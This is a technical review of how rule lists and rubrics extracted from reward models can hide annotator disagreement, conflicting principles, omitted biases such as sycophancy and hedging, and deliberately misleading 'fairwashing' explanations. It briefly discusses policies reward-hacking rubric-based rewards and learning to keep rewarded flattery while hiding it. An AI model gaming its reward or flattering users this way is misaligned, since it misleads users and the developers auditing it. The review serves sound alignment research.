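Sycophancy needed a different approach, because praise may be deserved. The judge has the model answer the same prompt again without the user's opinion, then scores how far the original answer moved towards what the user wanted to hear, compared with the new one.

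To set the initial weights, Gaebler and colleagues had Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and GPT-OSS 20B each read the constitution and rank sets of candidate responses. They then found weights that reproduced each model's choices, using a regression like that of Go and colleagues but fitted to rankings. After changing particular weights, they picked the highest-scoring candidate for each prompt and fine-tuned the same model to imitate those responses.

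Changing the weights had the expected effects:

- **Politics.** Raising the weight on conservative arguments and lowering the weight on liberal ones made all three models more conservative, including on seven groups of topics left out of training. The range was about as wide as the differences between existing models.
- **Helpfulness.** More weight on helpfulness made the models comply more fully with harmful requests. They became more helpful and more harmful together, so the weight sets a point on a trade-off without removing it.
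- **Side effects.** Changing the political weights had little effect on harmfulness. More weight on helpfulness did make some of the most conservative versions more liberal, especially with Gemma.

This is some evidence that editing written criteria can change a model's behaviour predictably, which Sodhi and colleagues left open for ARGO's rubrics. Predictable changes are easier to make here because the criteria are the reward itself rather than a summary of another reward.

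A model judging by a written principle evidently won't necessarily follow it. Gemma's fitted weight for sycophancy was positive, although the constitution it had just read discourages sycophancy. Qwen's was near zero and GPT-OSS's was negative. Gaebler and colleagues could see this before training and replaced the fitted weight with a penalty. This substantially reduced how much the models' ratings of a piece of writing depended on whether the user liked or disliked it.

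### A bias that the criteria cannot express

Gaebler and colleagues also tested whether a reward made of criteria would pick up a bias from its training labels. The task was to recommend one of two jobs, one held mostly by women and the other mostly by men. They changed a growing share of the labels to favour the stereotypical choice. Models trained with ordinary reward models increasingly recommended jobs by gender, and began to recommend films by gender too. The recommendations of models trained with the criteria changed little.

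The likely reason is that the criterion for discrimination measures how much a person's gender changed the answer, but not in which direction. The regression can therefore penalise or reward unequal treatment, but it cannot directly favour women for one job and men for the other.

The comparison was not quite even. The ordinary reward models were fine-tuned on 400 pairs, all from the job task. The criteria-based reward was fitted to 200 of those pairs and to unaltered rankings from the three other tasks, which would have diluted the bias. Fitting both on the same mixture would show how much of the protection against the bias comes from the criteria. A reward limited to written criteria would also miss a legitimate preference that no criterion can express.

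### Can rules replace a learned reward model?

None of these studies trained a policy by reinforcement learning on rules alone. Go and colleagues selected from finished responses, and Li and colleagues measured only the accuracy of the reward. Gaebler and colleagues changed the models' behaviour by training them to imitate responses from small, fixed sets. For harmful requests, each set had about four responses, including a refusal and a toned-down answer that the researchers had created. A model trained this way has little opportunity to find an answer that satisfies the judge but serves the user badly. Gaebler and colleagues acknowledge that stronger optimisation might lead to reward hacking, and cite Mahmoud and colleagues (2026) on policies that exploit rubric-based rewards.

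AutoRule used reinforcement learning but kept the learned reward, so its results support adding rules to a reward model but give little evidence about replacing one. Wang and Xiong could have trained a third version on the rules alone. It would probably have struggled, because such a reward gives the policy nothing to learn from whenever two responses satisfy the same number of rules.

The learned reward fills those gaps and covers qualities that nobody wrote a rule for. But it also brings back hidden preferences, which the rules were supposed to make visible. If flattery raises the learned reward and none of the 25 rules concerns it, the more flattering of two responses wins whenever they score equally on the rules. Developers who combine rules with a learned reward still need to find out which qualities the learned reward scores highly.

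## How a rule list can hide contradictory preferences

A rule list can mislead even if it names every quality a reward model scores highly, because it reads like the wishes of one consistent person. The model's training labels may come from annotators who want opposite things, or who want jokes in some kinds of conversation but not in others. Two rules that each hold in general can also favour different responses to the same prompt.

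### How a reward model can pick a minority's favourite

Suppose a user asks how to sharpen a kitchen knife. Answer A has no safety warning, B has a one-sentence warning and C has a page of warnings. Fifty-five percent of the annotators dislike warnings, so they rank A first, B second and C last. The other 45% want a warning but prefer a short one, so they rank B first, C second and A last.

The table shows how often each answer wins.

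| | Against A | Against B | Against C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (no warning) | – | 55% | 55% | 1.10 |
| B (one sentence) | 45% | – | 100% | 1.45 |
| C (one page) | 45% | 0% | – | 0.45 |

A majority of annotators can prefer response A to each of two alternatives even though response B wins more comparisons in total. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proved that an ordinary reward model ranks responses by total wins when its inputs leave out what divides the annotators. The paper calls this missing information hidden context, and it could be who the annotator was or which instructions they were following.

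The total is a version of the Borda count, a voting method that gives a candidate one point for every rival a voter ranks lower. Here A gets two points from 55% of the voters, so it averages 1.10 points across all voters. B gets one point from that 55% and two from the other 45%, so it averages 1.45.

Fitting the Bradley–Terry model to these percentages gives the same order. With A's score set to 0, B scores about 0.53 and C about −0.99. The reward model predicts that 63% of annotators will choose B over A, but only 45% do. Scores on a single scale can't make B beat C every time while A almost ties with both, so the best fit puts B too far ahead of A.

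A rule list extracted from this reward model might read "prefer a one-sentence warning to none, and no warning to a long one". It would agree with the reward model on all three pairs. The list describes answer B but doesn't show that most annotators prefer no warning at all.

Extracting the rules from the labels would change the list but would not reveal the split. If the three pairs are equally common, the list above matches 67% of the labels, while "the fewer warnings, the better" matches 70%, the most that any fixed order can match. A method that maximises agreement with the labels should therefore produce the majority's rule, and the other 30% of the labels would look like noise.

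The reward model's scores don't show the split either. A second group of annotators who all rank B above A and A above C, but choose inconsistently in exactly the proportions the fitted scores predict, would produce the same scores. A method that only queries the reward model, as ARGO does, therefore cannot distinguish a divided group from one that agrees but chooses inconsistently.

### How far the Borda result applies

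The proof assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons of every pair, and a reward model that can give any response any score. The second assumption matters because A would come out ahead if the annotators compared A with B more than 4.5 times as often as they compared each of the other pairs.

*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) repeats the Borda result, but also cites Dai and Fleisig's objection that an election has a fixed list of candidates. A chat model can write an enormous variety of responses, and the model changes as developers collect more data. The Borda result is a good reason to suspect that a reward model has averaged over a disagreement, but it can't be used to predict which response will win in a real dataset.

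The Borda winner, B, may also be a sensible compromise, since nobody ranks it last, while 45% of the annotators rank A last. Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a worse outcome. In their example, a company trains a chatbot to help students apply to college. Most of its customers have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. This is slightly more convenient for the majority but seriously harms the students who need the money.

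Comparisons do not record how much a choice matters to the person making it, so, as Siththaranjan and colleagues prove, no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone. The rule "leave out the Pell Grant" would correctly summarise the chatbot's reward, but a reader could not tell whom it hurts.

The Borda count also gives annotators a reason to lie. In the knife example, the 55% could pretend to prefer C to B. The totals would then be 1.10 for A, 1.00 for C and 0.90 for B, so A, their favourite, would win. A rule list for the new reward model would include "prefer a long warning to a short one", which is the opposite of what every annotator believes. Paid raters have little reason to try this, but users who want to influence a chatbot might.

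### Detecting disagreement from the labels

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a reward model that gives each response a range of possible scores instead of one. They call the approach distributional preference learning. In one version, the reward model outputs a mean $\mu$ and a spread $\sigma$ for each response, and the probability of choosing A over B is

$$P(\text{A chosen over B}) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_A-\mu_B}{\sqrt{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2}}\right)$$

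where $\Phi$ is the standard normal cumulative distribution. If the means are 1 point apart and both spreads are 0.5, the probability is 92%. With spreads of 2, it falls to 64%. Training can therefore explain unpredictable choices by widening the spread.

This version could reproduce the knife percentages almost exactly by giving B and C narrow ranges, with B's just above C's, and giving A a very wide range with a somewhat higher mean. A's wide range would show that the labels conflict on that response.

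The researchers tested the method on HH-RLHF. A reward model trained on the helpfulness and harmlessness halves together has no information about which of the two an annotator was judging. The researchers measured $r^2$, the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between responses. The rest comes from the spread of scores for each response, so a lower $r^2$ indicates more hidden context. The second version of the method predicts probabilities for a fixed set of score levels instead of a mean and spread.

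| Training labels | $r^2$, mean and spread | $r^2$, fixed score levels |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Harmlessness | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Both | 0.53 | 0.41 |

Both versions detected the mixture, but the figures are hard to interpret without a comparison, because an $r^2$ of 0.53 indicates mixed labels in one version and a single objective in the other. The researchers also knew about the split in advance. With an unfamiliar dataset, a low $r^2$ could come from careless labelling as well as real disagreement, and it doesn't show what the labellers disagree about. Siththaranjan and colleagues recommend reading the responses with the widest ranges to find out.

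They also used the ranges to make the reward model more cautious. They tested this on pairs of responses to jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chat model into producing harmful content. An ordinary reward model trained on both halves of the data preferred the harmful response for 25.1% of the prompts. Scoring each response by the bottom of its range reduced this to 20.3% when the model predicted a mean and spread, and to 13.4% when it used fixed score levels. Accuracy on the helpfulness labels was about 2 points lower than the ordinary model's 68.2%.

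Penalising contested responses works when they are the dangerous ones. But in the knife example, it would penalise answer A, the majority's favourite, only because people disagree about it.

### Preferences that reverse between datasets

Developers often combine several preference datasets to train one reward model. Movva and colleagues checked whether the preferences in five datasets agree. They chose a set of general features and used GPT-5-mini to detect them in 10,000 random pairs from each dataset. They then estimated each feature's effect on the win rate, controlling for length as before.

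Several preferences reversed:

- **Jokes.** A flippant joke in place of substantive advice raised the win rate on Reddit and LMArena and lowered it on HH-RLHF.
- **Informal tone.** LMArena users strongly preferred it, while PRISM's largest effect was a preference against it.
- **Criticism.** Reddit users preferred responses that stressed harms and negative consequences. Annotators in Community Alignment preferred responses that didn't.

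Some of these differences are unsurprising. The Reddit labels come from upvotes on comments, and a joke can be a good comment. PRISM's conversations are about controversial topics, where a joke is riskier. The people, the prompts and the responses all differ between the datasets, so we can't tell from the comparison which of these caused a reversal.

Pooling datasets with opposing preferences can remove those preferences from the rule list. Suppose the rule "choose the more informal response" correctly predicts the choice in 60% of the pairs from one dataset and 40% of an equal number from another. Its combined accuracy is 50%, so a filter like the one in Inverse Constitutional AI would have no basis for keeping it. Tone would then seem irrelevant to anyone reading the list, although it affected the choices in both datasets.

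A preference can also depend on context within a single dataset. In Community Alignment, emphasising environmental sustainability lowered a response's win rate by 34 points. Movva and colleagues read the examples and found that sustainability was usually irrelevant to the prompt. Hostility to environmentalism seems a less likely explanation, because 75% of the annotators described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. The rule "Avoid discussing sustainability" would fit these labels well, but it would be a bad rule for a question about reducing household waste.

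### Annotators who disagree with the average

Community Alignment also records which annotator made each choice, so Movva and colleagues could measure disagreement between individuals. They gave each annotator $a$ a separate coefficient for each feature $j$ and assumed that these coefficients follow a normal distribution:

$$\beta_{j,a} \sim \mathcal{N}(\beta_j,\ \tau_j^2)$$

Here $\beta_j$ is the average effect and $\tau_j$ measures how much annotators differ. Together they give an estimate of the dissent rate, the share of annotators whose preference is opposite to the average. The last column below is calculated from the published, rounded values in the other two.

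| Feature of a response | Average effect $\beta_j$ | Spread $\tau_j$ | Dissent rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses prose instead of a list | −0.37 | 0.42 | 19% |
| Drafts text without an outline or letter template | −0.25 | 0.22 | 13% |
| Emphasises sustainability | −0.28 | 0.22 | 10% |
| Gives practical suggestions instead of an ethical or philosophical critique | +0.39 | 0.22 | 4% |
| Does not discuss food | +0.02 | 0.07 | 39% |

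The choice between paragraphs and bullet points was by far the most divisive feature. On average, using paragraphs instead of bullet points lowered a response's win rate by 48 points, yet Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% of annotators prefer paragraphs. (The 19% in the table differs because of rounding.) The rule "use bullet points" would be one of the most accurate in a list for this dataset, but it would be wrong for those annotators.

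The 18% is estimated from a fitted normal distribution, not counted directly, and that distribution would describe annotators poorly if they fell into two distinct camps. The ranking of features by how much they divide annotators seems more dependable. Movva and colleagues calculated it separately for two random halves of the annotators, and the correlation between the two rankings was 0.77.

### When two rules favour different responses

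Even if all annotators agree on the rules, they still have to decide what to do when two rules conflict. Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, call this freedom to decide "discretion", by analogy with the discretion of judges. They measured it on the harmlessness half of HH-RLHF and on PKU-SafeRLHF, another safety dataset.

The 21 principles came from Collective Constitutional AI, an earlier project that drew up principles with public input. For each principle, GPT-4o labelled which response in each pair followed it better, or that neither clearly did. A conflict occurs when at least one principle favours one response and at least one favours the other.

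Principles conflicted in 15–20% of response pairs. In the rest, either every relevant principle favoured the same response or no principle favoured either. The conflict rate depends heavily on the list. Buyl and colleagues note that adding principles makes it more likely that at least one applies, but probably also creates more conflicts. Their own list includes both "prioritize the common good" and "value individual liberty", which are bound to conflict sometimes.

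In one published example, a user asks how to convince a friend that atheism is right. One response asks the user to consider how belief in God might be good for the friend, and the other asks how the user wants to persuade the friend. GPT-4o rated the first as better following the principles of balancing both sides and avoiding harm, and the second as better following the principles of being helpful and obedient. The human annotator and Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the first response, while DeepSeek-V3 chose the second. Each choice follows some of these principles and violates others.

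Buyl and colleagues then worked out each annotator's priorities from how often the annotator favoured each principle when it conflicted with another. In HH-RLHF, the human annotators most often favoured rejecting conspiracy theories, avoiding racism and sexism, and rejecting cruelty, though no principle prevailed in every conflict. Helpfulness, obedience and free speech ranked near the bottom, as one would expect from annotators looking for harmless answers.

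The next table shows how far the models' priorities differed from the humans'. Each figure is roughly the share of principle pairs whose order in the model's ranking is the opposite of their order in the ranking based on human labels. A random ranking would average 50%.

| Model | HH-RLHF | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model trained on the dataset (Llama-3 8B) | 14.3% | 15.9% |
| Reward model trained on the dataset (Mistral-7B) | 20.5% | 16.1% |
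| GPT-4o | 35.1% | 25.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 36.6% | 22.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 52.8% | 16.1% |

The reward models learned the humans' priorities fairly well, so a faithful summary of a reward model should include those priorities. The three chat models' priorities were less close to the humans', especially on HH-RLHF. These chat models date from 2024, and newer ones may have different priorities.

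Human priorities also depend on what people are asked to judge. PKU-SafeRLHF has separate labels for which response is more helpful and which is safer. The priorities behind the helpfulness and safety labels differed from those behind the dataset's general preference labels by 25.6% and 32.1%, at least as much as the priorities of any of the three chat models did.

A weakness of the study is that it relies on GPT-4o to judge which response each principle favours. When all the relevant principles favoured one response, the human annotators in HH-RLHF still chose the other 28.9% of the time, while GPT-4o did so less than 1% of the time. Buyl and colleagues call the human deviations arbitrary, but GPT-4o may have misjudged the responses in some of these cases.

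### Why an unordered list leaves the decision to the judge

An LLM judge that applies an unordered rule list faces the same conflicts and has to settle them by its own priorities. Two judges could follow all 21 principles and still choose different responses in as many as 15–20% of pairs.

Inverse Constitutional AI's lists and ARGO's final rubrics both leave the judge to decide which rule takes priority when rules conflict. Counting votes, as Clifford and colleagues did, removes that discretion but gives more weight to topics with more rules, a priority that nobody chose. For example, three formatting rules that favour one response would outvote a safety rule that favours the other.

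Chance can also settle conflicts between principles. Buyl and colleagues quote Anthropic's description of how it trained Claude on an early constitution. In that training, the model used one randomly drawn principle each time it revised or compared responses, so when two principles conflicted, the draw determined which one applied.

### What the remedies cost

Developers can extract a separate list for each group of annotators, as Findeis and colleagues did for two regional groups in PRISM and Sodhi and colleagues did for ordinary users and policy experts. This works only if the dataset records the difference between annotators that explains their conflicting preferences. In Community Alignment, the effect of prose versus lists on annotators' preferences varied significantly with age, education and gender, but not with country or political views, so separate rule lists for each country would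 probably have missed this variation. If annotators disagreed only because they understood the instructions differently, the dataset may not record this.

Smaller groups also make every estimate less certain. The numbered-list rule applied to about 79 pairs in AlpacaEval, so its accuracy has a standard error of about 5 points. Dividing those pairs among four groups would raise it to about 10 points for each group. Even then, someone would have to decide which group's list a chat model should follow.

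Movva and colleagues tried a more limited form of separation, in which each annotator had a personal weight for prose versus lists and every other weight was the same for everyone. With up to 16 of an annotator's conversations for training, this improved AUC on that person's other conversations by at most 1.1%. The gain is small, but it shows that developers can personalise a harmless feature such as formatting without also giving users answers that match their politics.

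Adding conditions to the rules deals with contradictions between contexts. "Use an informal tone in casual conversation, but not on contentious subjects" could fit both Reddit and PRISM. But conditions also make the list longer, and each rule applies to fewer pairs and has less evidence behind it. At the extreme, Hitzig and colleagues produced a separate rubric for every prompt. Such rubrics can be very specific, but they don't summarise anything. Conditions cannot resolve the knife example, where people disagree about the same prompt.

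Stating priorities helps with conflicts between rules. Buyl and colleagues give each principle $c$ a priority weight $w_c$, and estimate the probability that an annotator sides with $c$ over $c'$ as

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w_c-w_{c'})}}$$

If "avoid harm" has a weight of 1.0 and "be helpful" has a weight of 0.2, annotators side with avoiding harm in 69% of conflicts. A reader learns much more from these weights than from the two rules alone. The weights are also more accurate than a strict ranking, which would put the wrong principle first in the other 31% of conflicts.

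But this applies the Bradley–Terry formula to principles instead of responses, so it hides disagreement in the same way. The 69% could mean that every annotator puts safety first 69% of the time, or that 69% of annotators always do and the rest never do. Estimating the weights also requires a lot of data. There are 210 possible pairs of the 21 principles, but the HH-RLHF test set has only about 350 to 470 pairs of responses with any conflict between principles. Buyl and colleagues did not test whether a judge would follow the weights if its instructions included them.

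The shortest way to show disagreement in a rule list is to report a dissent rate beside each rule, as in "Use bullet points (18% of annotators prefer paragraphs)". The list should also give each rule's average effect, because a high dissent rate can be trivial. In the Community Alignment table, 39% of annotators dissent from the preference against discussing food, but hardly anyone's choices depend on it.

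A rule's error rate does not determine its dissent rate. A rule that matches 70% of the labels could have no dissenters, if every annotator follows it 70% of the time, or 30% dissenters, if 30% of annotators never follow it and the rest always do. Distinguishing these cases requires many labels from each annotator and a record of who made each choice, which is expensive for new datasets and impossible for existing ones without annotator IDs.

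## How a rule list can leave preferences out

Developers can add priorities and dissent rates only to rules already on a list, and some preferences are missing from it. A preference may be left out if the two responses in each pair never differ on it, nobody proposes it as a rule, a filter removes it, it is hard to put into words, or the judge applies it without being instructed to.

### Differences the pairs never contain

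Annotators can express preferences only about ways the responses differ. Movva and colleagues call these differences a dataset's measurable preferences. Developers can use WIMHF to find them before paying for labels.

PRISM and Community Alignment both asked annotators to start a conversation about values with a chat model, but the two datasets measure different things. PRISM's responses came from 21 models and differ mostly in style, tone and whether the model engaged with the question. Community Alignment used a single model to write four responses with "diverse values", and these differ more in content, for example in whether they offer practical suggestions or advice about mindset. A list extracted from PRISM is therefore likely to be about tone and refusals, even if the annotators cared just as much about content.

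The choice of prompts can also hide a preference. This probably explains the 34-point penalty for emphasising sustainability in Community Alignment, where the topic was usually irrelevant to the prompt. Suppose people dislike advice about recycling when they ask for a birthday menu, but want it when they ask what to do with an old fridge. If the dataset contains menus but no fridges, the list will include "avoid discussing sustainability" without the exception. A reward model trained on the same labels will still score answers about fridges, and it may penalise the useful ones. Movva and colleagues warn developers about such associations and suggest collecting responses that guard against them.

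### What proposing and filtering can miss

The language model that proposes the rules may not propose the right one. For example, Inverse Constitutional AI's top ten rules for LMArena missed the votes for unsafe answers. The algorithm can also discard a good candidate before testing it, because it keeps only one rule from each cluster. Findeis and colleagues warn that this may happen when there are too few clusters. If a cluster holds 19 versions of "gives clear steps" and one rule about putting the steps in a safe order, the safety rule has a 1 in 20 chance of being kept.

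The filter can then remove a rule that is always right. Suppose Inverse Constitutional AI tests two candidates on 100 pairs with its default settings:

| "Select the response that..." | Correct | Wrong | Does not apply | Net | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| recommends urgent care for dangerous symptoms | 9 | 0 | 91 | +9 | dropped, applies to under 10% |
| is longer | 55 | 45 | 0 | +10 | kept |

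The evidence for the dropped rule is much stronger. A rule no better than chance would be right on all 9 pairs only 0.2% of the time, but it would be right on 55 or more of 100 pairs about 18% of the time. The dropped rule may also matter more, since a mistake about dangerous symptoms could kill someone.

Without the filter, a list can fill up with rules that fit a couple of training pairs but fail on new ones, as Clifford and colleagues found. If the algorithm tested 400 rules that were no better than chance, and each applied to 9 pairs, about one would get a perfect score by luck.

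But the threshold is a percentage, so collecting more data doesn't help. In a set of 10,000 pairs, the rule about symptoms would apply to about 900, which is plenty of evidence, and the filter would still drop it. A minimum number of pairs would make more sense. Even then, the rule would rank below the one about length, because +9 is less than +10.

These small losses can add up. Ten rules that were always right, and that each applied to a separate set of 9 pairs, would together predict 90 of the 100 choices, but the default filter would remove all ten.

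### Preferences that are hard to put into words

On average, WIMHF has no usable description for about 12 of its 32 features, and it leaves them out of its later analysis. Those features may still represent differences that annotators care about. Movva and colleagues seem to have calculated the features' 67% share of the reward model's signal from all 32, so the features with usable descriptions may account for less than 67%.

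Inverse Constitutional AI loses such preferences earlier because it starts from sentences of ten words or fewer. A preference that depends on a subtle combination of tone, topic and phrasing is unlikely to become a candidate rule.

### Preferences the judge already has

An ARGO rubric can omit a criterion, such as a penalty for invented facts, if the judge already applies it. A reader then can't tell from the rubric whether the reward model ignores invented facts or the judge already penalises them.

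Inverse Constitutional AI is less prone to this problem when it selects rules, because it tests each rule against the labels, regardless of what the judge would have chosen without the rule. The problem returns when a judge applies the finished list.

One check would be to give the list to a second judge with different habits. If agreement fell sharply, the first judge was probably relying on something missing from the list, although the second judge might just be worse at following instructions.

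### Biases measured without a rule list

Comparing a rule list with biases measured by other means can show what the list omits. *One Bias After Another* tests four recent reward models and one older one, mostly on questions with known answers, so that researchers can check whether an irrelevant property outweighs correctness.

A test of length preference used school maths problems, comparing an incorrect answer with two correct ones of about 170 and 480 words. The older model favoured the long correct answer much more than the short one. Several newer models did the opposite and sometimes preferred a concise wrong answer to a long correct one. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for long answers, and apparently overcorrected.

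Hedging had a large effect in all five. When the correct answer began with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think", accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%.

To measure sycophancy, the researchers kept only the questions that a reward model got right on its own, then added a user's suggestion of a wrong answer. The reward models favoured the user's wrong answer between 24% and 63% of the time.

Moving the correct answer to a different position among the options also changed the results by 2% to 28%, depending on the reward model. The older model strongly favoured the last option.

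The strangest bias concerns the style of particular language models. The researchers had ten language models estimate how probable each of 4,800 chat responses was. For a model $m$, they calculated

$$\Delta s_m = s_m - \text{median of the other models' } s$$

where $s$ is the log-probability of the response divided by its length in bytes. If one model gives a response −0.5 and the median of the others is −0.6, $\Delta s_m$ is 0.1, and the response is unusually typical of that model. The average strength of the correlation with reward was only about 0.1, but each reward model had correlations of 0.2 to 0.4, positive or negative, with some language models. That corresponds to 4–16% of the variation in how the responses rank.

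This last correlation pools responses to different prompts, whose rewards are not strictly comparable, so part of it may reflect differences between the prompts. Comparing the two responses to each prompt would be a better test.

The researchers also tried to remove each bias by subtracting a single direction from the reward model's internal activations. This reduced the length, hedging and position biases, but they found no such simple correction for sycophancy or model style. Position bias is therefore fairly simple inside a reward model, although few rule lists would mention it.

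### The words reward models like least

Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) used single tokens instead of response pairs. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, they had ten open reward models score every token in their vocabularies as the answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" A token is a word or fragment of text, and each vocabulary contains about 128,000 or 256,000 of them.

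The smallest model gave "LOVE" 4.56 and "love" at most 4.34, so even capitalisation affected the score. Near the bottom, "pathologist" scored −9.25, almost as low as "killers" at −9.31. The rankings varied considerably between reward models, even those from the same developer, and common tokens tended to score too high.

More seriously, the reward models gave low scores to words for some groups of people, including "Jews" and "Black people". Christian and colleagues suggest this may be a side effect of training for harmlessness. If these words appeared mostly in toxic responses, a reward model could learn to penalise the words themselves, much as it could learn to penalise mentions of sustainability from prompts where the topic was irrelevant.

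Movva and colleagues point out that it is unclear how far these scores apply to normal use. Reward models see few one-word answers in training, and a low score for a group's name as the answer to a question about "the greatest thing ever" doesn't mean that an essay on the group's history would score badly. An edit test that swapped group names in ordinary answers would be more informative.

A rule list drawn from ordinary response pairs could have shown only some of these biases:

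| Bias | Could a list have shown it? |
|---|---|
| Length | Yes, because most pairs differ in length |
| Hedging | Yes, and WIMHF found it in HH-RLHF |
| Siding with a user who is wrong | Partly: ARGO's rubric for general users mentions confirming the user's view, but not how often this outweighs accuracy |
| Position of the right answer | Very unlikely, because few ordinary prompts list options |
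| Style of a particular model | Very unlikely: the pairs contain the differences, but they are hard to describe and a judge could not reliably detect them |
| Words for groups of people | Unlikely, because two responses to the same prompt rarely differ mainly in which group they name |
| Common words | Unlikely, because the effect would be spread thinly over every response |

Even when a rule list includes a preference, it would give less information than a measurement of that preference. The rule "Prefer confident answers" could describe a harmless tie-breaker or a preference strong enough to rank a wrong answer above a correct one.

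### Accurate lists that mislead people

An omission does the most harm when the list looks complete. In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) tested this using records of about 32,000 defendants and a classifier that predicts whether a defendant released on bail will flee or commit another crime.

Lakkaraju and Bastani first asked 47 law students which facts the classifier should and should not use. The students most often objected to race and gender, and most often approved of previous time in jail and previous failures to appear in court. The researchers then built a classifier that used race and gender but neither of the approved facts, along with three rule lists that closely imitated it.

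In the main study, 41 of the students each saw either the classifier or one of the lists and said whether they trusted the classifier enough to deploy it.

| What the student saw | Race and gender | Approved facts | Agreement with the classifier | Would trust it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The classifier itself | included | omitted | 100% | 9.1% |
| First list | included | included | 98.9% | 10% |
| Second list | omitted | omitted | 97.3% | 70% |
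| Third list | omitted | included | 98.2% | 88% |

Each group had only about ten students, so the 9.1% is probably one student out of 11. The differences are still too large to attribute to chance. The instructions had warned the students that the explanations showed correlations and not causes, but the warning evidently did not help much.

They could hardly have noticed the omission from fidelity scores either. The list that included race and gender scored 0.7 percentage points higher than the most trusted list, a difference of about 56 of the 8,000 defendants in the test set. The lists without race scored nearly as well because other facts about a defendant carry much of the same information.

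Lakkaraju and Bastani also prove that a misleading list can have perfect fidelity. Their proof uses two properties that always have the same value. The classifier relies on one and the list uses the other, so the list matches every choice the classifier makes but gives the wrong reason for it.

### Fairwashing

Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019), in *Fairwashing*, showed that a company could search for misleading lists automatically. Their algorithm, LaundryML, looks for the rule list that minimises

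$$(1-\beta)\times\text{disagreement} + \beta\times\text{unfairness} + \lambda K$$

Here disagreement is the share of cases in which the list and the original model differ, and $K$ is the number of rules. Unfairness is the gap between two groups in how often they get a favourable prediction. Raising $\beta$ produces lists that look fairer but imitate the model less well.

Researchers generated 600 rule lists for each of two datasets. They then picked the list with the highest fidelity from those that at least halved the unfairness.

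| Prediction | Model's unfairness | List's unfairness | List's fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income above $50,000 (men and women) | 0.13 | 0.058 | 90.8% |
| Reoffending within two years (by race) | 0.17 | 0.080 | 74.8% |

On the income data, an auditing tool ranked gender as the second most important feature in the original model and the least important in the rule list.

The result for reoffending is less impressive, because the list gets a quarter of the model's decisions wrong, and a careful auditor might reject it. However, its fidelity is about the same as the 76% that ARGO's rubrics reached, so rubrics accepted at that level could also leave out a major preference. Aïvodji and colleagues did not test whether the lists fooled anyone.

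A follow-up paper, *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues, 2021), found that deceptive rule lists can also work on new cases and for other models, so testing a list on held-out data is not enough to catch the deception.

### How far this applies to reward models

The proof also applies to reward models. Suppose that in a set of response pairs, every flattering answer uses bullet points and no other answer does. The rule "prefer bullet points" would then reproduce every choice of a reward model that rewards only flattery. The consequences are worse than in the bail case, because a policy can learn during training to drop the bullet points and keep the flattery.

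The trust figures are harder to apply to reward models. The law students had clear views about race and gender, whereas someone reading a rubric may not be looking for any particular property. The bail lists also consisted of exact conditions on a table of facts, while a rubric depends on a judge's interpretation. The reward-model studies did not measure whether reading a rule list made people trust a reward model too much.

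Lakkaraju and Bastani, and Aïvodji and colleagues, also set out to mislead. An honest method doesn't deliberately avoid damaging rules, but it may leave one out if a harmless substitute agrees with the model nearly as well. A company that publishes a rubric for its own reward model could have a reason to choose the harmless version.

### Why a partial list is still useful

An incomplete rule list can still reveal a fault. WIMHF exposed the LMArena votes against refusing toxic requests, and flipping some of those labels made a reward model much safer. That repair is useful even if WIMHF missed other preferences.

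This argument supports using lists to find problems. It doesn't support using them to declare a reward model safe. A harmful rule on a list gives developers something to investigate, but the absence of one may only mean that it dropped out along the way. Most of the law students who saw a list without race and gender seem to have missed that distinction. (The study had no group who saw nothing at all, so it cannot show whether a partial list is worse than no list.)

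### Safeguards

Developers could publish the pairs that a list fails to explain, sorted by topic and by the difference in reward, so that outsiders could look for missing rules. It would also help to show which pairs the judge gets right without the list, since those can hide a missing rule too. Publishing the unexplained pairs works badly as a safeguard when a list predicts decisions correctly for the wrong reason. The most trusted bail list left less than 2% of the cases unexplained, and race was influencing decisions in the cases it did explain.

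Searching for rare preferences requires more data and a look at the candidate rules before the filter removes them. Findeis and colleagues did this when they picked possible biases by hand, and they deliberately included some rules that applied to few pairs. They tested on roughly 13,000 preferences, so a rule that applies to 1% of pairs would still have about 130 test pairs, which gives a standard error of about 4 percentage points.

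If the pairs never differ on a property, somebody has to write new pairs that do, like those *One Bias After Another* used to measure the penalty for hedging. As with edit tests, this is much easier when studying a reward model than when studying a finished dataset of human labels.

Different lists can fit equally well, so it helps to compare several. Lakkaraju and Bastani let six other students explore different explanations of the bail classifier, including how it treated defendants of different races. Only one of the six trusted the classifier, which is close to the result for students who saw the classifier itself, though the sample is tiny. Publishing the alternatives would also make it harder for anyone to pick only the list that suits a prejudice.

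The 2021 fairwashing study proposes measuring how much unfairness varies among all high-fidelity explanations. For a reward model, developers could extract one rule list that must include a rule about flattery and another that must not. If both lists agreed with the model on nearly the same share of pairs, developers could not tell from those pairs whether the model rewards flattery and would need an edit test.

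However, lists extracted from the same pairs can all have the same gap. Ten lists from Community Alignment might all include "avoid discussing sustainability", and none would mention the old fridge.
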